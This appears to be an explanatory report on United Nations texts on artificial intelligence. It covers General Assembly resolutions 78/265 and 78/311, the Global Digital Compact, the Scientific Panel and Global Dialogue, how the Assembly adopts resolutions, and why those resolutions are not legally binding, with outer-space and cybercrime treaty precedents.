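# United Nations instruments on artificial intelligence and the governance of general-purpose AI

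## General-purpose AI and the United Nations bodies that deal with it

The main United Nations texts on artificial intelligence (AI) are a few years old. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. The General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, adopted its first resolution on AI in March 2024. It has since created a panel of 40 scientists and a yearly meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first held in Geneva in July 2026. Over the same years, a handful of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, have built AI models that can write, program, translate and answer hard questions in science, but none of the Assembly's resolutions sets rules for those companies.

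### Models, systems and uses

The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes AI systems as machines that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, text, recommendations or decisions. For most of the field's history, each system did one kind of task. AlphaFold, for example, has predicted the three-dimensional structures of more than 200 million proteins, but it cannot do unrelated tasks such as drafting a letter. General-purpose AI means models, and systems built on them, that can do a wide range of tasks, not only one their designers had in mind. ChatGPT can draft letters, find faults in computer programs and explain tax forms without being retrained for each task.

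This breadth comes from the way developers train the models. They have a neural network repeatedly guess the next small piece of a very large body of text, code and images. The network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and each wrong guess shifts the weights a little. Guessing well takes grammar, facts and some grasp of how arguments run, so the trained network is useful for tasks that nobody listed in advance. Researchers often call such a network a foundation model. Economists use the similar term "general-purpose technologies" for steam power, electricity and now AI, because these spread through the whole economy. AlphaFold is part of a general-purpose technology in that sense, but it is not general-purpose AI.

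A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable at a given time, and the companies and laboratories that train such models are frontier developers. Because the field keeps advancing, a model that was at the frontier in 2023 is now well behind it. On GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science questions, the best models answered 36% correctly in 2023 and around 95% by 2026, according to the UN Panel's report.

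Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a disputed term for AI that equals or surpasses people across most intellectual tasks. People who use it disagree about which tasks count and whether to compare AI with an average adult or an expert. The Panel lists AGI and "superintelligence" among the labels the field has used over time, but its section on what AI is defines neither. "General-purpose AI" and "artificial general intelligence" are often confused because the terms are so similar. General-purpose AI is already on sale and can be recognised by what it does. People still disagree about whether any existing system qualifies as AGI, but a legal text can cover the products on sale without settling that question.

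The terms model, system and use also need to be distinguished. A *model* is the trained network, in effect a file of weights on a company's servers that does nothing until someone gives it an input. A *system* is a product that someone builds on the model, such as a chat application open to anybody or a note-taking tool that a software firm sells to hospitals. The note-taking tool has its own instructions, filters and link to patient records. A *use* is what a person does with the system. For example, a doctor might have the note-taking tool write up a consultation, or a patient at home might ask the chat application whether chest pain can wait until Monday.

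The Panel stresses how much such uses differ. General-purpose AI is well suited to paperwork and cuts the time health workers spend on it. But people also consult the same systems about possible diagnoses, where a fluent but false answer can do serious harm. About one in four chatbot conversations reportedly concerns health or wellness.

Different people control the model, the system and the use, so it matters which of them a rule addresses. A rule about uses applies to the doctor and the hospital, and a rule about systems applies to the software firm. Only a rule that covers models applies to the company that trained the network in its role as trainer, although many developers also sell systems and would be covered by rules about those. A rule about models may still not be enough. The UN Panel holds that evaluators should test the deployed system together with its tools, surroundings and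 users, because the model alone is the wrong unit to test. The developer's control also depends on how it releases the model. Some developers publish the weights, and anyone can then download such an "open-weight" model, build a system on it and remove the safeguards, without the developer being able to recall it.

### Who builds frontier models, and where the computing power is

Companies in the United States and China develop almost all leading general-purpose models. The best-known American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the best-known Chinese ones are DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Other countries also produce general-purpose models. The Panel mentions Mistral in Europe, Falcon in the United Arab Emirates, and GigaChat and YandexGPT in Russia, along with projects in India, Japan and South Korea.

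According to the Panel, institutions in the United States produced 59 "notable" models in 2025 (about 55%), those in China produced 35 (about 33%) and those in the rest of the world produced 13 (about 12%). Private firms produced 91% of these models, so company managers mostly make the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. "Notable" is a wider category than "frontier", and the production of frontier models is probably more concentrated than these shares suggest.

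Computing power, or "compute", is a large part of the reason. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, which few organisations can afford. The Panel cites estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers (large clusters of such chips), China 15% and the rest of the world 10%.

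Those widely cited percentages are less certain than they look. They come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), which uses a dataset of known clusters as of March 2025. The dataset's coverage is low. It shows China's share rising to about 40% at the start of 2022 and then falling back, but Pilz and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the rise was real or only reflected which clusters they had managed to count. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, gives much the same split for May 2025.

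The figures are also out of date. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a unit of measure. If that pace held, capacity grew nearly fivefold between the count in March 2025 and the Panel's report in July 2026. Most of the chips in use by then would have been installed after the count, and the US share may have risen or fallen. There is no serious doubt that the United States leads by a wide margin, but it is unclear whether its share is 65% or 80%.

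Pilz and colleagues also point out that location differs from control, since a cluster in one country may belong to a company from another, and customers anywhere can rent time on it through cloud services. Ownership is at least as concentrated as location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. A start-up in Nairobi may train its models on these companies' chips, but it does not set the terms of access.

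The chips depend on a few suppliers. The Panel names three steps in the chain at which one company has 80% or more of the world market: ASML, in the Netherlands, for the most advanced chip-printing machines; TSMC, in Taiwan, for leading-edge manufacture; and Nvidia, in the United States, for design. Stanford HAI's figure for Nvidia is lower, at over 60%, but it measures the share of all installed computing power, with Google and Amazon contributing much of the rest. So governments other than those in Washington and Beijing have some influence over frontier AI, including Taiwan's, which has no seat in the General Assembly.

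### How the General Assembly adopts a text

Each of the General Assembly's 193 member states has one vote, regardless of its computing power, and none has a veto. Six Main Committees, in which all members may sit, work through most of the agenda by subject and recommend drafts to the plenary, where the whole Assembly takes its final decisions. The UN's page *Functions and powers of the General Assembly* lists the committees' subjects: disarmament and international security (the First Committee), economic and financial matters (the Second), social, humanitarian and cultural matters (the Third), special political questions and decolonisation (the Fourth), administration and budget (the Fifth), and law (the Sixth). An AI draft about weapons belongs in the First Committee and one about development in the Second, but some texts go straight to the plenary.

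A sponsor, normally a member state, writes the first draft of a resolution. Other delegations then review it in informal consultations, often line by line, and put square brackets around any words they dispute. The sponsor formally submits, or "tables", the draft, and the UN Secretariat translates it into the six official languages and circulates it at least a day before the decision. If the draft would cost money, the Secretary-General must first estimate the cost.

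States that strongly support a draft text can co-sponsor it, and the number of co-sponsors is an early sign of how widely it is supported. A Russian draft on AI in November 2026 had four co-sponsors: Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua.

The finished resolution is, grammatically, one very long sentence. It opens with preambular paragraphs, which begin with words such as "Recalling" or "Noting with concern" and give the reasons for acting. The operative paragraphs follow. They are usually numbered, begin with a present-tense verb, and state what the Assembly has decided or wants done. The UN's *Drafting Resolutions*, a guide for students who simulate the Assembly, ranks some of these verbs by strength, from the neutral "Requests" through "Calls upon" and "Urges" to "Demands", which is rare. Under the guide, the preamble may be somewhat vague, but the operative part should be precise.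 Anyone reading an AI resolution should therefore check which part a phrase is in, because if a danger appears only in the preamble, the Assembly may have acknowledged it without asking anyone to address it.

The General Assembly adopts roughly 80% of its resolutions by consensus, meaning without a vote. Consensus is weaker than unanimity. The UN's *How Decisions are Made at the UN* explains that a state may dislike parts of a text, let it pass and then record its reservations, as long as no state objects strongly enough to ask for a vote. Assembly resolutions are generally recommendations, and a government that voted against one is less likely to act on it, so sponsors value consensus highly. The first AI resolution, drafted by the United States, passed by consensus on 21 March 2024, according to 王 (2026), in *联合国大会通过首个有关人工智能的决议*, a China News Service report reposted by the portal Sina.

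The preference for consensus gives a single reluctant state considerable leverage. It can threaten to break the consensus and win concessions in return for not doing so. The UN's *Action Phase*, another guide in the same series, explains that this leverage is limited because the other states can call a vote, win it, and remove the concessions if the reluctant state demands too much. Sponsors weigh a weaker text that every state lets through against a stronger one that passes over open objections.

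When a vote is held, a simple majority decides most questions, but recommendations on peace and security, budgetary matters and a few other subjects need a two-thirds majority. Abstentions are not counted when calculating the majority. Any delegation may request a recorded vote, in which case the minutes show how each state voted.

In late November 2026, the Second Committee approved a Russian draft on support for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue by 79 votes to 57. Brazil, China and India voted in favour, and the United States and the European Union objected. Коммерсантъ's *Зампостпреда при ООН* reports 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which draws on a UN press release, reports 47. The discrepancy doesn't affect the result because abstentions don't count as votes cast. The draft received 58% of the 136 votes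 that counted, although 79 states are fewer than half the membership. Under a two-thirds rule, it would have needed 91 votes. The draft still needed the plenary's approval to become a General Assembly resolution, and the plenary was due to consider it in December 2026.

### Other UN bodies

Three other UN bodies deal with AI. The Security Council, the one UN organ whose resolutions can bind all member states, debates AI as a matter of international security. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that at the Council's meeting in September 2026, the American representative rejected global governance of AI, while the Chinese side called for limits and close cooperation. UNESCO works from its 2021 recommendation. The Better World Campaign's *UN System, Explained* (2025), a briefing by an American group that supports the UN, describes that recommendation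 as the basis of a later Assembly resolution. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications and their technical standards, holds the AI for Good Global Summit. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) places the summit within weeks of the first Global Dialogue.

### The main UN texts on AI

- **November 2021:** UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence.
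- **21 March 2024:** General Assembly resolution 78/265, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems for sustainable development.
- **1 July 2024:** General Assembly resolution 78/311, on international cooperation in AI capacity-building (help for states to gain the skills, computing power, data and institutions they need to use and govern AI).
- **22 September 2024:** Global Digital Compact, an annex to the Pact for the Future (General Assembly resolution 79/1).
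- **24 December 2024:** General Assembly resolution 79/239, on AI in the military domain.
- **26 August 2025:** General Assembly resolution 79/325, on the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.
- **1 July 2026:** Preliminary report of the Scientific Panel.
- **24 November 2026:** Second Committee draft on support for the Panel and the Dialogue, with the date as Russia's UN mission gives it in 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026).

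## What the General Assembly's AI resolutions say

Most of what the General Assembly has asked for on civilian AI is in three texts from 2024: resolution 78/265, which the United States led, resolution 78/311, which China led, and the AI part of the Global Digital Compact. Their sentences are long and heavily qualified, which makes it easy to overstate or understate what the Assembly asked for. In resolution 78/265, for instance, the Assembly asks for AI systems to be tested before release. The same resolution has a clause that is not a ban, though it looks like one when quoted alone.

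### Resolution 78/265: the American text

The United States tabled its draft on 11 March 2024 with 54 other sponsors, not including China. Ten days later the draft had 123 co-sponsors, including China, according to an Associated Press report in Asharq Al-Awsat, *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*. The American ambassador told the Assembly that her country had worked on the wording with more than 120 others, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*.

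The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development* (2024) presents AI mainly as a tool for reaching the goals of the 2030 Agenda, and AI's risks mainly as possible obstacles to them. The 2030 Agenda is a sustainable development plan that UN members adopted in 2015, with 17 goals such as ending poverty and improving health.

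The resolution has 13 operative paragraphs. In the first two, the Assembly "resolves" to bridge "digital divides" (gaps in access to AI and other digital technology) between and within countries and to promote safe AI in support of the 2030 Agenda. Neither paragraph gives a particular government or agency a task. In paragraph 3, the Assembly encourages states, and invites companies and others, to develop rules and frameworks for AI that leave room for innovation and entrepreneurship.

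In paragraph 4, the Assembly calls upon states to help developing countries and invites everyone else to join in. It lists seven ways to help, including better connectivity, affordable technology, research funding, and access to data and computing power. Mentions of technology transfer come with the phrase "on mutually agreed terms", which occurs four times in the operative part and means that the technology's owner can refuse.

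Paragraph 5 deals with human rights and paragraph 6, by far the longest, with safeguards. In paragraph 7 the Assembly "urges" states to share good practice on data governance and to cooperate on it. This is the only "urges" in the resolution, and the strongest verb it directs at states, according to the ranking in the UN's drafting guide.

In the ninth paragraph, which is devoted to companies, the Assembly encourages the private sector to obey applicable international and domestic laws and to act in line with the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a voluntary standard under which firms should look for and remedy the harm they do to people's rights. The first part adds nothing, since companies already have to obey those laws. The second would matter for an AI developer that took it seriously, but the standard was written for all businesses, and the Assembly does not say what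 it would involve for a company that trains models.

The remaining paragraphs concern further discussion, the work of UN agencies "within their respective mandates and resources", and the UN's role. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), a legal note published for the American Society of International Law, states that the resolution sets goals and principles but creates no rules, starts no process towards a binding agreement and proposes no international body. The note also finds the resolution new because it connects AI with sustainable development thoroughly and with very broad support.

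### How one clause works

Paragraph 6(b) is the clause on testing before release, and it repays a slow reading. It depends on the opening words of paragraph 6, so the two have to go together. With the qualifications taken out, the Assembly encourages states to promote safe AI by encouraging measures to test AI systems before anyone deploys them. The full version of the clause has these parts:

1. The main verb is "Encourages".
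2. The addressees are "all Member States" and, "where applicable, other stakeholders", a term that takes in companies, universities and civil society.
3. Three conditions follow. States should act "where appropriate", "in line with their national priorities and circumstances", and while keeping their own distinct national approaches to regulation.
4. The aim is to promote safe, secure and trustworthy AI for the benefit of all, with particular thought for developing countries.
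5. The means is "Encouraging effective measures, that promote innovation".
6. The measures should serve the "identification, classification, evaluation, testing, prevention and mitigation of vulnerabilities and risks".
7. The time for them is during design and development and "prior to the deployment and use" of AI systems.

The fifth part matters most. The Assembly encourages states to encourage measures for testing AI systems, rather than to test the systems themselves or make developers test them. A government could do everything the Assembly asks here by urging its developers to test their models. It could also do nothing and reply that it had found action inappropriate in its national circumstances.

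The sixth part is a good list, and the seventh puts testing where it is most useful. But the clause doesn't specify who tests, which systems they test, what dangers they look for, what counts as passing, who sees the results, or what happens to a system that fails.

A firmer clause was possible at the time. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* notes that the words "safe, secure and trustworthy" come from an executive order President Biden signed in October 2023. That order required developers of powerful AI systems to share their safety test results with the American government. Within five months of imposing this duty on developers at home, the same administration sponsored a UN resolution that offered only a double encouragement. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the softer UN text still stands.

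### Safeguards before and after release

Weak verbs don't make the list in paragraph 6 worthless. Besides testing before deployment, the UN General Assembly encourages several things that apply afterwards, or throughout a system's life:

- ways for users and outsiders to find and report technical weaknesses, misuse and "artificial intelligence incidents" once a system is in use (6(c));
- risk monitoring and risk management, with disclosure of how they work, and impact assessments "as appropriate" (6(e));
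- investment in safeguards, including physical security and the security of the AI systems themselves (6(f));
- common frameworks for training and testing systems, chiefly against bias and discrimination but also against "misuse or other harm" (6(h));
- notice, explanation, human oversight and redress where an AI system makes or supports decisions about people (6(k));
- risk and impact assessments to protect human rights (6(l));
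- sharing of information about risks among the organisations involved in making and running AI systems, "including advanced artificial intelligence systems" (6(n)).

In 6(g) the Assembly also encourages watermarks and labels for AI-generated content. A government drafting a law on general-purpose models could take many of its headings from this paragraph, the longest in the resolution, which covers testing before release, incident reporting, security, disclosure and human oversight. The resolution therefore addresses safeguards as well as development.

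The list does not distinguish more dangerous systems from less dangerous ones. Apart from a passing reference to "advanced" systems in 6(n), the same encouragements apply to a large new model and to a program that sorts mail. Only the human rights clause in paragraph 5 deals with holding back a system that turns out to be too risky.

On the day of the adoption, American officials described AI's risks in stronger terms than the resolution does. The American ambassador spoke of the many existential challenges that AI poses, and Vice President Harris, in a statement on the adoption, spoke of "catastrophic risks to all of humanity". Neither "existential" nor "catastrophic" appears in the resolution. The preamble's long list of risks begins with slower development and wider digital divides, continues with bias, discrimination, damage to reliable information and loss of privacy, and ends with "accidents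 and compound threats from malicious actors".

### The clause that looks like a ban

In paragraph 5, the Assembly calls upon all states and, "where applicable", others to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that nobody could operate without breaking international human rights law, or that pose "undue risks" to people's human rights. This is the most strongly worded sentence in the three texts, and a reader who saw it in a news summary could reasonably conclude that the UN has prohibited some AI systems.

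The clause applies to the use of such a system, so a company can build and train one without violating it. The Assembly does not identify any system or practice that falls under the clause, or appoint anyone to decide which ones do. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, bans specific practices such as social scoring.

The first test is also very hard to meet, because a general-purpose model that can draft a lawful letter is not impossible to operate lawfully, whatever else people do with it. The second test, "undue risks", could cover more, but each government can decide for itself what "undue" means. Campaigners can quote the clause against, say, a city that scans faces in a crowd, but it does not oblige the city to stop.

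Some of the coverage made the resolution sound firmer than it is. *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, an article by Mishra for the UN's own news service, describes it as the Assembly's first on "regulating" AI. The article also says the Assembly urged all states and the private sector to develop rules, but paragraph 3 "encourages" states and "invites" everybody else to do so. Mishra and IISD, a research institute on sustainable development, both quote the "refrain from or cease" clause correctly, but neither adds that the clause names no systems. IISD also gives the date of the draft, 11 March, as the date of adoption.

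A clearer case of an invented ban is CNews's coverage of the Russian draft that the Second Committee approved in November 2026. CNews wrote in a subheading that the West disagreed with a "ban on monopolisation" of AI, but below it reported only that the sponsors had called it important to keep AI from becoming the monopoly of a few companies and states.

### Resolution 78/311: the Chinese text

The Assembly adopted China's resolution in July 2024 without a vote, as it had the American one. It had more than 140 co-sponsors, according to the Xinhua report in China Daily, *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024), and the United States supported it.

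The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) is narrower in subject than the American text, and nearly all of its 15 operative paragraphs concern capacity-building. The Assembly encourages governments to include AI in their development plans and to raise financing and technical assistance for poorer countries, and calls upon them to widen access to infrastructure, knowledge and skills. Paragraph 5 lists what richer states might offer: policy exchanges, technology transfer (again on mutually agreed terms), staff training, joint laboratories, AI centres, seminars and workshops. In several paragraphs, the Assembly asks UN agencies and development banks to do more capacity-building within their existing resources.

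The resolution's requests do not include testing, incident reporting or risk management. The operative part mentions risk twice. Paragraph 1 lists "minimizing its risks" among the aims of cooperation, and in paragraph 7 the Assembly encourages states to consider benefits and risks when they expand the use of open-source AI and similar tools. Paragraph 7 also includes a request to counteract racism and other forms of algorithmic bias, which is the closest the resolution comes to a safeguard.

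The July preamble says much less about risk than the March one. In March the Assembly recognised that badly designed or malicious AI systems "pose risks that could" have a long list of specific effects. In July it dropped the list and said that the same systems "could pose potential risks and challenges". Both passages follow an acknowledgement of what AI can do for development. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds this pairing of opportunity and risk across international texts on AI and treats it as one of their organising principles.

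The Chinese text, adopted in July, is firmer on another point. In March, near the middle of a long paragraph about companies, the Assembly had recognised a need for more collaboration towards a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" in AI. In July it used the same phrase in a separate paragraph, which *called upon* the international community to provide such an environment.

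In the last paragraph, the Assembly "requests" the Secretary-General to report to it at its eightieth session on the challenges that developing countries face in AI capacity-building, with recommendations. The request specifies who is to act, what he is to produce and by when, so anyone can check whether it was done. The Assembly could be this precise because it was instructing the UN's own chief official, not a government or a company. He must prepare the report "within existing resources, processes and documents", so it comes with no new money and may become part of another report.

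China and Zambia also hosted a meeting on AI capacity-building, which UN Web TV's *High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence* presents as a follow-up to the resolution.

### The AI part of the Global Digital Compact

The Compact, by contrast, consists mostly of promises in the first person plural, such as "we will" and "we commit to". World leaders adopted it at a summit, together with the Pact for the Future. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology, called its adoption unanimous and described it as containing the first truly universal agreement on the international governance of AI (Gill (2024), in *Global Digital Compact*). "Unanimous" somewhat overstates the consensus. The Assembly adopted the Pact without a vote, but only after voting 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider an amendment to it that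 Russia had proposed.

The last of the Compact's five objectives concerns AI. Governments promise to assess where AI is going and promote scientific understanding of it, make their national approaches to governance compatible, help developing countries build capacity, and promote transparency, accountability and human oversight. These commitments are general directions more than specific tasks, so no government could easily fail to meet them.

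Two further promises are concrete: to establish a scientific panel on AI within the UN, and to start a global dialogue on AI governance. The Assembly carried out both with resolution 79/325, which it adopted by consensus, according to *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). No other passage in the three texts led as directly to a result as the promises of the panel and the dialogue.

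To build capacity, governments promise in the Compact to form partnerships for training and for access to open AI models, data and computing power. They ask the Secretary-General to propose voluntary ways to fund this. They also call on technical standards organisations to work together on AI standards that uphold safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights. These organisations can act on the request as part of their normal work, but the Compact does not specify which risks the standards should cover.

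The passage most relevant to the work of model developers is outside the AI objective, in the part on a safe online space. In it, governments call on technology companies and developers to keep working on solutions to the harm AI-generated content can cause, and to report publicly on their actions. The examples include labels, watermarks and safeguards in the training of AI models, so the Assembly has at least once asked developers directly for something in the training process. The passage covers harms from content, such as hate speech and discrimination, and does not address the separate problem of a model that could help someone break into a power company's network.

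### Later resolutions

In July 2025 the Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in Central Asia, which Tajikistan introduced for the region's five states. The draft, the UN General Assembly's *Role of artificial intelligence in creating new opportunities for sustainable development in Central Asia* (2025), has seven operative paragraphs. Three repeat paragraphs of the Chinese resolution almost word for word, and a fourth reuses the Compact's language about open models, data and computing power. The draft adds a request that Central Asian countries develop ways to measure what AI does for their development, and a paragraph in which the Assembly "notes" that the region is drawing up self-regulation measures.

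In this resolution, the Assembly noted "the initiative on the establishment of" a regional AI centre in Dushanbe, the Tajik capital. Noting an initiative acknowledges that it exists without approving or funding it. Press reports overstated this. Azernews' *UN General Assembly adopts AI resolution initiated by Tajikistan* (2025), relying on the Tajik foreign ministry, reported that the resolution included the establishment of the centre, and Central Asian Light's *UN Adopts Tajikistan-Initiated Resolution on AI for Sustainable Development in Central Asia* called the centre a central element.

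The United States opposed even that much, calling the centre duplicative and refusing to share its costs, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Resolutions on UN Cooperation with Parliaments*. It also dissociated itself from the paragraph reaffirming the 2030 Agenda, saying the Agenda was incompatible with American sovereignty. Sixteen months earlier, the United States had made the same Agenda the stated purpose of its own AI resolution.

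Tajikistan was behind another resolution. International Diplomat reports that on 31 August 2026 the Assembly proclaimed an International Day of Safe, Secure and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence, to begin in 2027. The day's name uses a phrase from President Biden's revoked order.

### The texts side by side

| | Resolution 78/265 | Resolution 78/311 | Compact, AI objective | Central Asia resolution |
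|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Safe AI in the service of the 2030 Agenda | AI capacity-building in developing countries | International governance of AI | AI for development in one region |
| Main addressees | Member states; companies in a few clauses | Member states, UN bodies, the Secretary-General | The governments themselves | Member states, UN agencies |
| Strongest verb towards states | "Urges" (good practice on data governance) | "Calls upon" (access to infrastructure and skills) | "Commit to" (the Panel and the Dialogue) | "Encourages" (training, technology transfer) |
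| Money attached | None | None; the report must use existing resources | None; a request for voluntary financing options | None |
| Follow-up | No report or review of its own | One report by the Secretary-General | The Panel and the Dialogue | None |
| General-purpose or frontier models | Neither term; "large language models" once, "advanced" systems once | Neither term; "large language models" once | Neither term; open models as a resource to share | Neither term; open models as a resource to share |

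The first two resolutions mention large language models, the kind of general-purpose model behind ChatGPT. In both, the Assembly is concerned with linguistic diversity and wants the training data to include more of the world's languages.

A count of clauses gives a rough measure of emphasis. Each operative paragraph counts as one clause, unless it has lettered parts, in which case each part counts as a clause and the opening words do not. A clause counts as capacity-building if the Assembly asks anyone to close a digital divide, to help developing countries with skills, infrastructure, technology or funds, or to report on such help. It counts as safety if the Assembly asks anyone to test AI systems or to find, report or manage the risks in them. A clause may count as both or neither. The count excludes the Compact because its promises have a different form.

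| | Clauses | Capacity-building | Testing or risk management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/265 | 35 | 12 | 7 |
| Resolution 78/311 | 15 | 11 | 0 |
| Central Asia resolution | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Together | 57 | 27 | 7 |

In resolution 78/265, the capacity-building clauses are 1, 2, 4(a) to 4(g), 6(p), 6(q) and 10, and the safety clauses are 6(b), 6(c), 6(e), 6(f), 6(h), 6(l) and 6(n). In resolution 78/311, the capacity-building clauses are 1 to 5, 8 to 11, 13 and 15. In the Central Asia text, they are 1, 3, 5 and 7.

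Some of these decisions are debatable. Someone else might count the "refrain from or cease" clause as safety, or paragraph 7 of the Chinese resolution, under which states should weigh benefits and risks. Such changes would shift a figure by two or three but leave the overall pattern the same. Capacity-building has almost four times as many clauses as safety, and every safety clause comes from the American resolution of March 2024.

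Within that resolution the two subjects are much closer in number, with twelve clauses on help for developing countries and seven on safety. The seven forms of help in paragraph 4 come under "calls upon", while all seven safety clauses come under the softer "encourages" and are preceded by the three conditions about national circumstances.

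## What a United Nations text can legally require

The General Assembly's AI resolutions use weak verbs, but stronger ones would not have made the resolutions binding. Even if the Assembly had written that every developer "shall" test its models before release, no company or government would have had a legal duty to obey. The reason is in the UN Charter, the 1945 treaty that set up the organisation and defined the powers of each of its organs.

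### The General Assembly's powers under the Charter

The General Assembly can mostly only make recommendations to governments. Article 10 of the UN Charter allows it to discuss anything within the Charter's scope and to make recommendations to member states or the Security Council. Articles 11, 13 and 14 apply that power to particular fields, including disarmament, economic and social cooperation, and the development of international law. Under Article 12, the Assembly may not make recommendations on a dispute or situation that the Security Council is dealing with unless the Council asks. AI fits easily within these articles, so the Assembly may address it as often as it likes, but governments need not follow its recommendations.

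The exceptions concern the running of the UN itself. Under Article 17, the Assembly approves the budget and sets each member's share. A state must pay its share even of items it voted against. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, applied this rule to peacekeeping costs in *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), after the Soviet Union and others refused to pay. Under Article 19, a state that falls two years behind can lose its vote in the Assembly.

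Article 22 of the UN Charter lets the General Assembly create bodies to help it with its work. Resolution 79/325, which set up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, is a decision of this kind, and it took effect regardless of individual governments' views. But it creates duties only within the UN. It does not require governments to follow the Panel's findings or developers to give the Panel data.

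Everything else in the AI resolutions is soft law, which sets out expected conduct without creating a legal obligation. Natorski applies the term more broadly to the AI commitments that states have negotiated in multilateral bodies. He adds that states still make the decisive choices, although companies and campaigners now attend many of the meetings.

### How a recommendation can gain legal weight

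A recommendation can later become legally important, and the most debated way is through customary law. This unwritten law arises when states generally act in a certain way because they believe the law requires it. Lawyers call this belief *opinio juris*, and without it a common practice is only a habit or a courtesy. For example, states protected one another's ambassadors from arrest for centuries before they put the rule into a treaty in 1961. Custom binds even states that never signed anything, except those that objected persistently while the rule was forming.

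An Assembly resolution can serve as evidence of that belief. The ICJ set out the test in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), an advisory opinion the Assembly had requested. Opponents of nuclear weapons pointed to a long series of resolutions, beginning in 1961, in which the Assembly had declared their use illegal. The Court answered that resolutions are not binding but may sometimes help to prove that a rule exists. Whether a particular resolution does so depends on its content, the conditions of its adoption, and whether states accept it as a statement of law. A series of resolutions may also show such a belief developing over time.

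The Court found that the nuclear resolutions showed deep concern but did not establish an agreed rule. Many states had voted against them or abstained, and the nuclear powers and their allies continued to rely on deterrence.

In 1960 the General Assembly adopted Resolution 1514, on the independence of colonies, by 89 votes to none, with nine abstentions. It declared that all peoples "have the right to self-determination". Colonies then became independent throughout the decade. Although the resolution was formally a recommendation, the ICJ treated it as a statement of customary law in its 2019 opinion on the *Chagos Archipelago*.

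A UN text can also have a more modest influence when later texts copy its wording. Delegations prefer to reuse phrases that every member has already allowed through, because new wording invites new objections. Resolution 78/265, as quoted in *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution*, states that human rights "must be respected, protected and promoted throughout the life cycle" of AI systems. CNews reports nearly the same wording in the Russian draft of November 2026, which the United States opposed. Repetition does not make such a phrase binding, but it does make it a likely candidate for the first draft of any treaty, and in a treaty it would bind the parties.

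### Two paths from resolution to treaty

The Assembly can also start the drafting of a treaty, which has produced far more law than custom has. The classic example is outer space. On 13 December 1963, the Assembly unanimously adopted resolution 1962 (XVIII), a declaration of nine legal principles on the use of space. That day, it also recommended that states consider turning such principles into an international agreement.

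One of the nine principles dealt with private companies. The Soviet Union had wanted to reserve space for governments, while the United States wanted to let firms operate there too. Under their compromise, private operators may work in space only if their own state authorises and continually supervises them, and that state is responsible to other states for what they do. The rule became Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, which the Assembly endorsed on 19 December 1966. The treaty opened for signature on 27 January 1967 and entered into force on 10 October that year. It now has more than 110 parties, and Article VI is one reason a company such as SpaceX needs government licences for its launches.

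This took under four years, in the middle of the Cold War, but conditions were favourable. Only two states could put people into orbit, both wanted the rules, and both had said in 1963 that they would respect the declaration. There was also hardly any private space industry to object.

The UN cybercrime convention began with General Assembly resolution 74/247, which Russia proposed and the Assembly adopted on 27 December 2019 by 79 votes to 60, with 33 abstentions. The United States and the members of the European Union voted against it because they saw no need for a new treaty beside the Council of Europe's 2001 Budapest Convention on cybercrime. In the resolution, the Assembly *decided* to establish a committee of government experts to write a convention. Because this decision concerned the UN's own bodies, a simple majority was enough to make it effective.

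The opponents then joined the committee because otherwise others would have written the text without them. Negotiating sessions ran from February 2022 to August 2024, and the Assembly adopted the convention without a vote on 24 December 2024. More than 60 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not. The convention is not yet in force. It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. The UN convention on organised crime, which also needed 40 ratifications, took almost three years from signature to entry into force, so entry into force in 2028 would be normal for this one.

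| | Outer space | Cybercrime | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | Declaration of principles, December 1963 | Decision to set up a drafting committee, December 2019 | Resolution 78/265, March 2024 |
| Support | Unanimous | 79 to 60, 33 abstentions | Without a vote |
| Mandate to draft a treaty | Recommendation to consider one, same day | In the resolution itself | None |
| Treaty text adopted or endorsed | December 1966 | December 2024 | None |
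| In force | October 1967 | Not yet | None |

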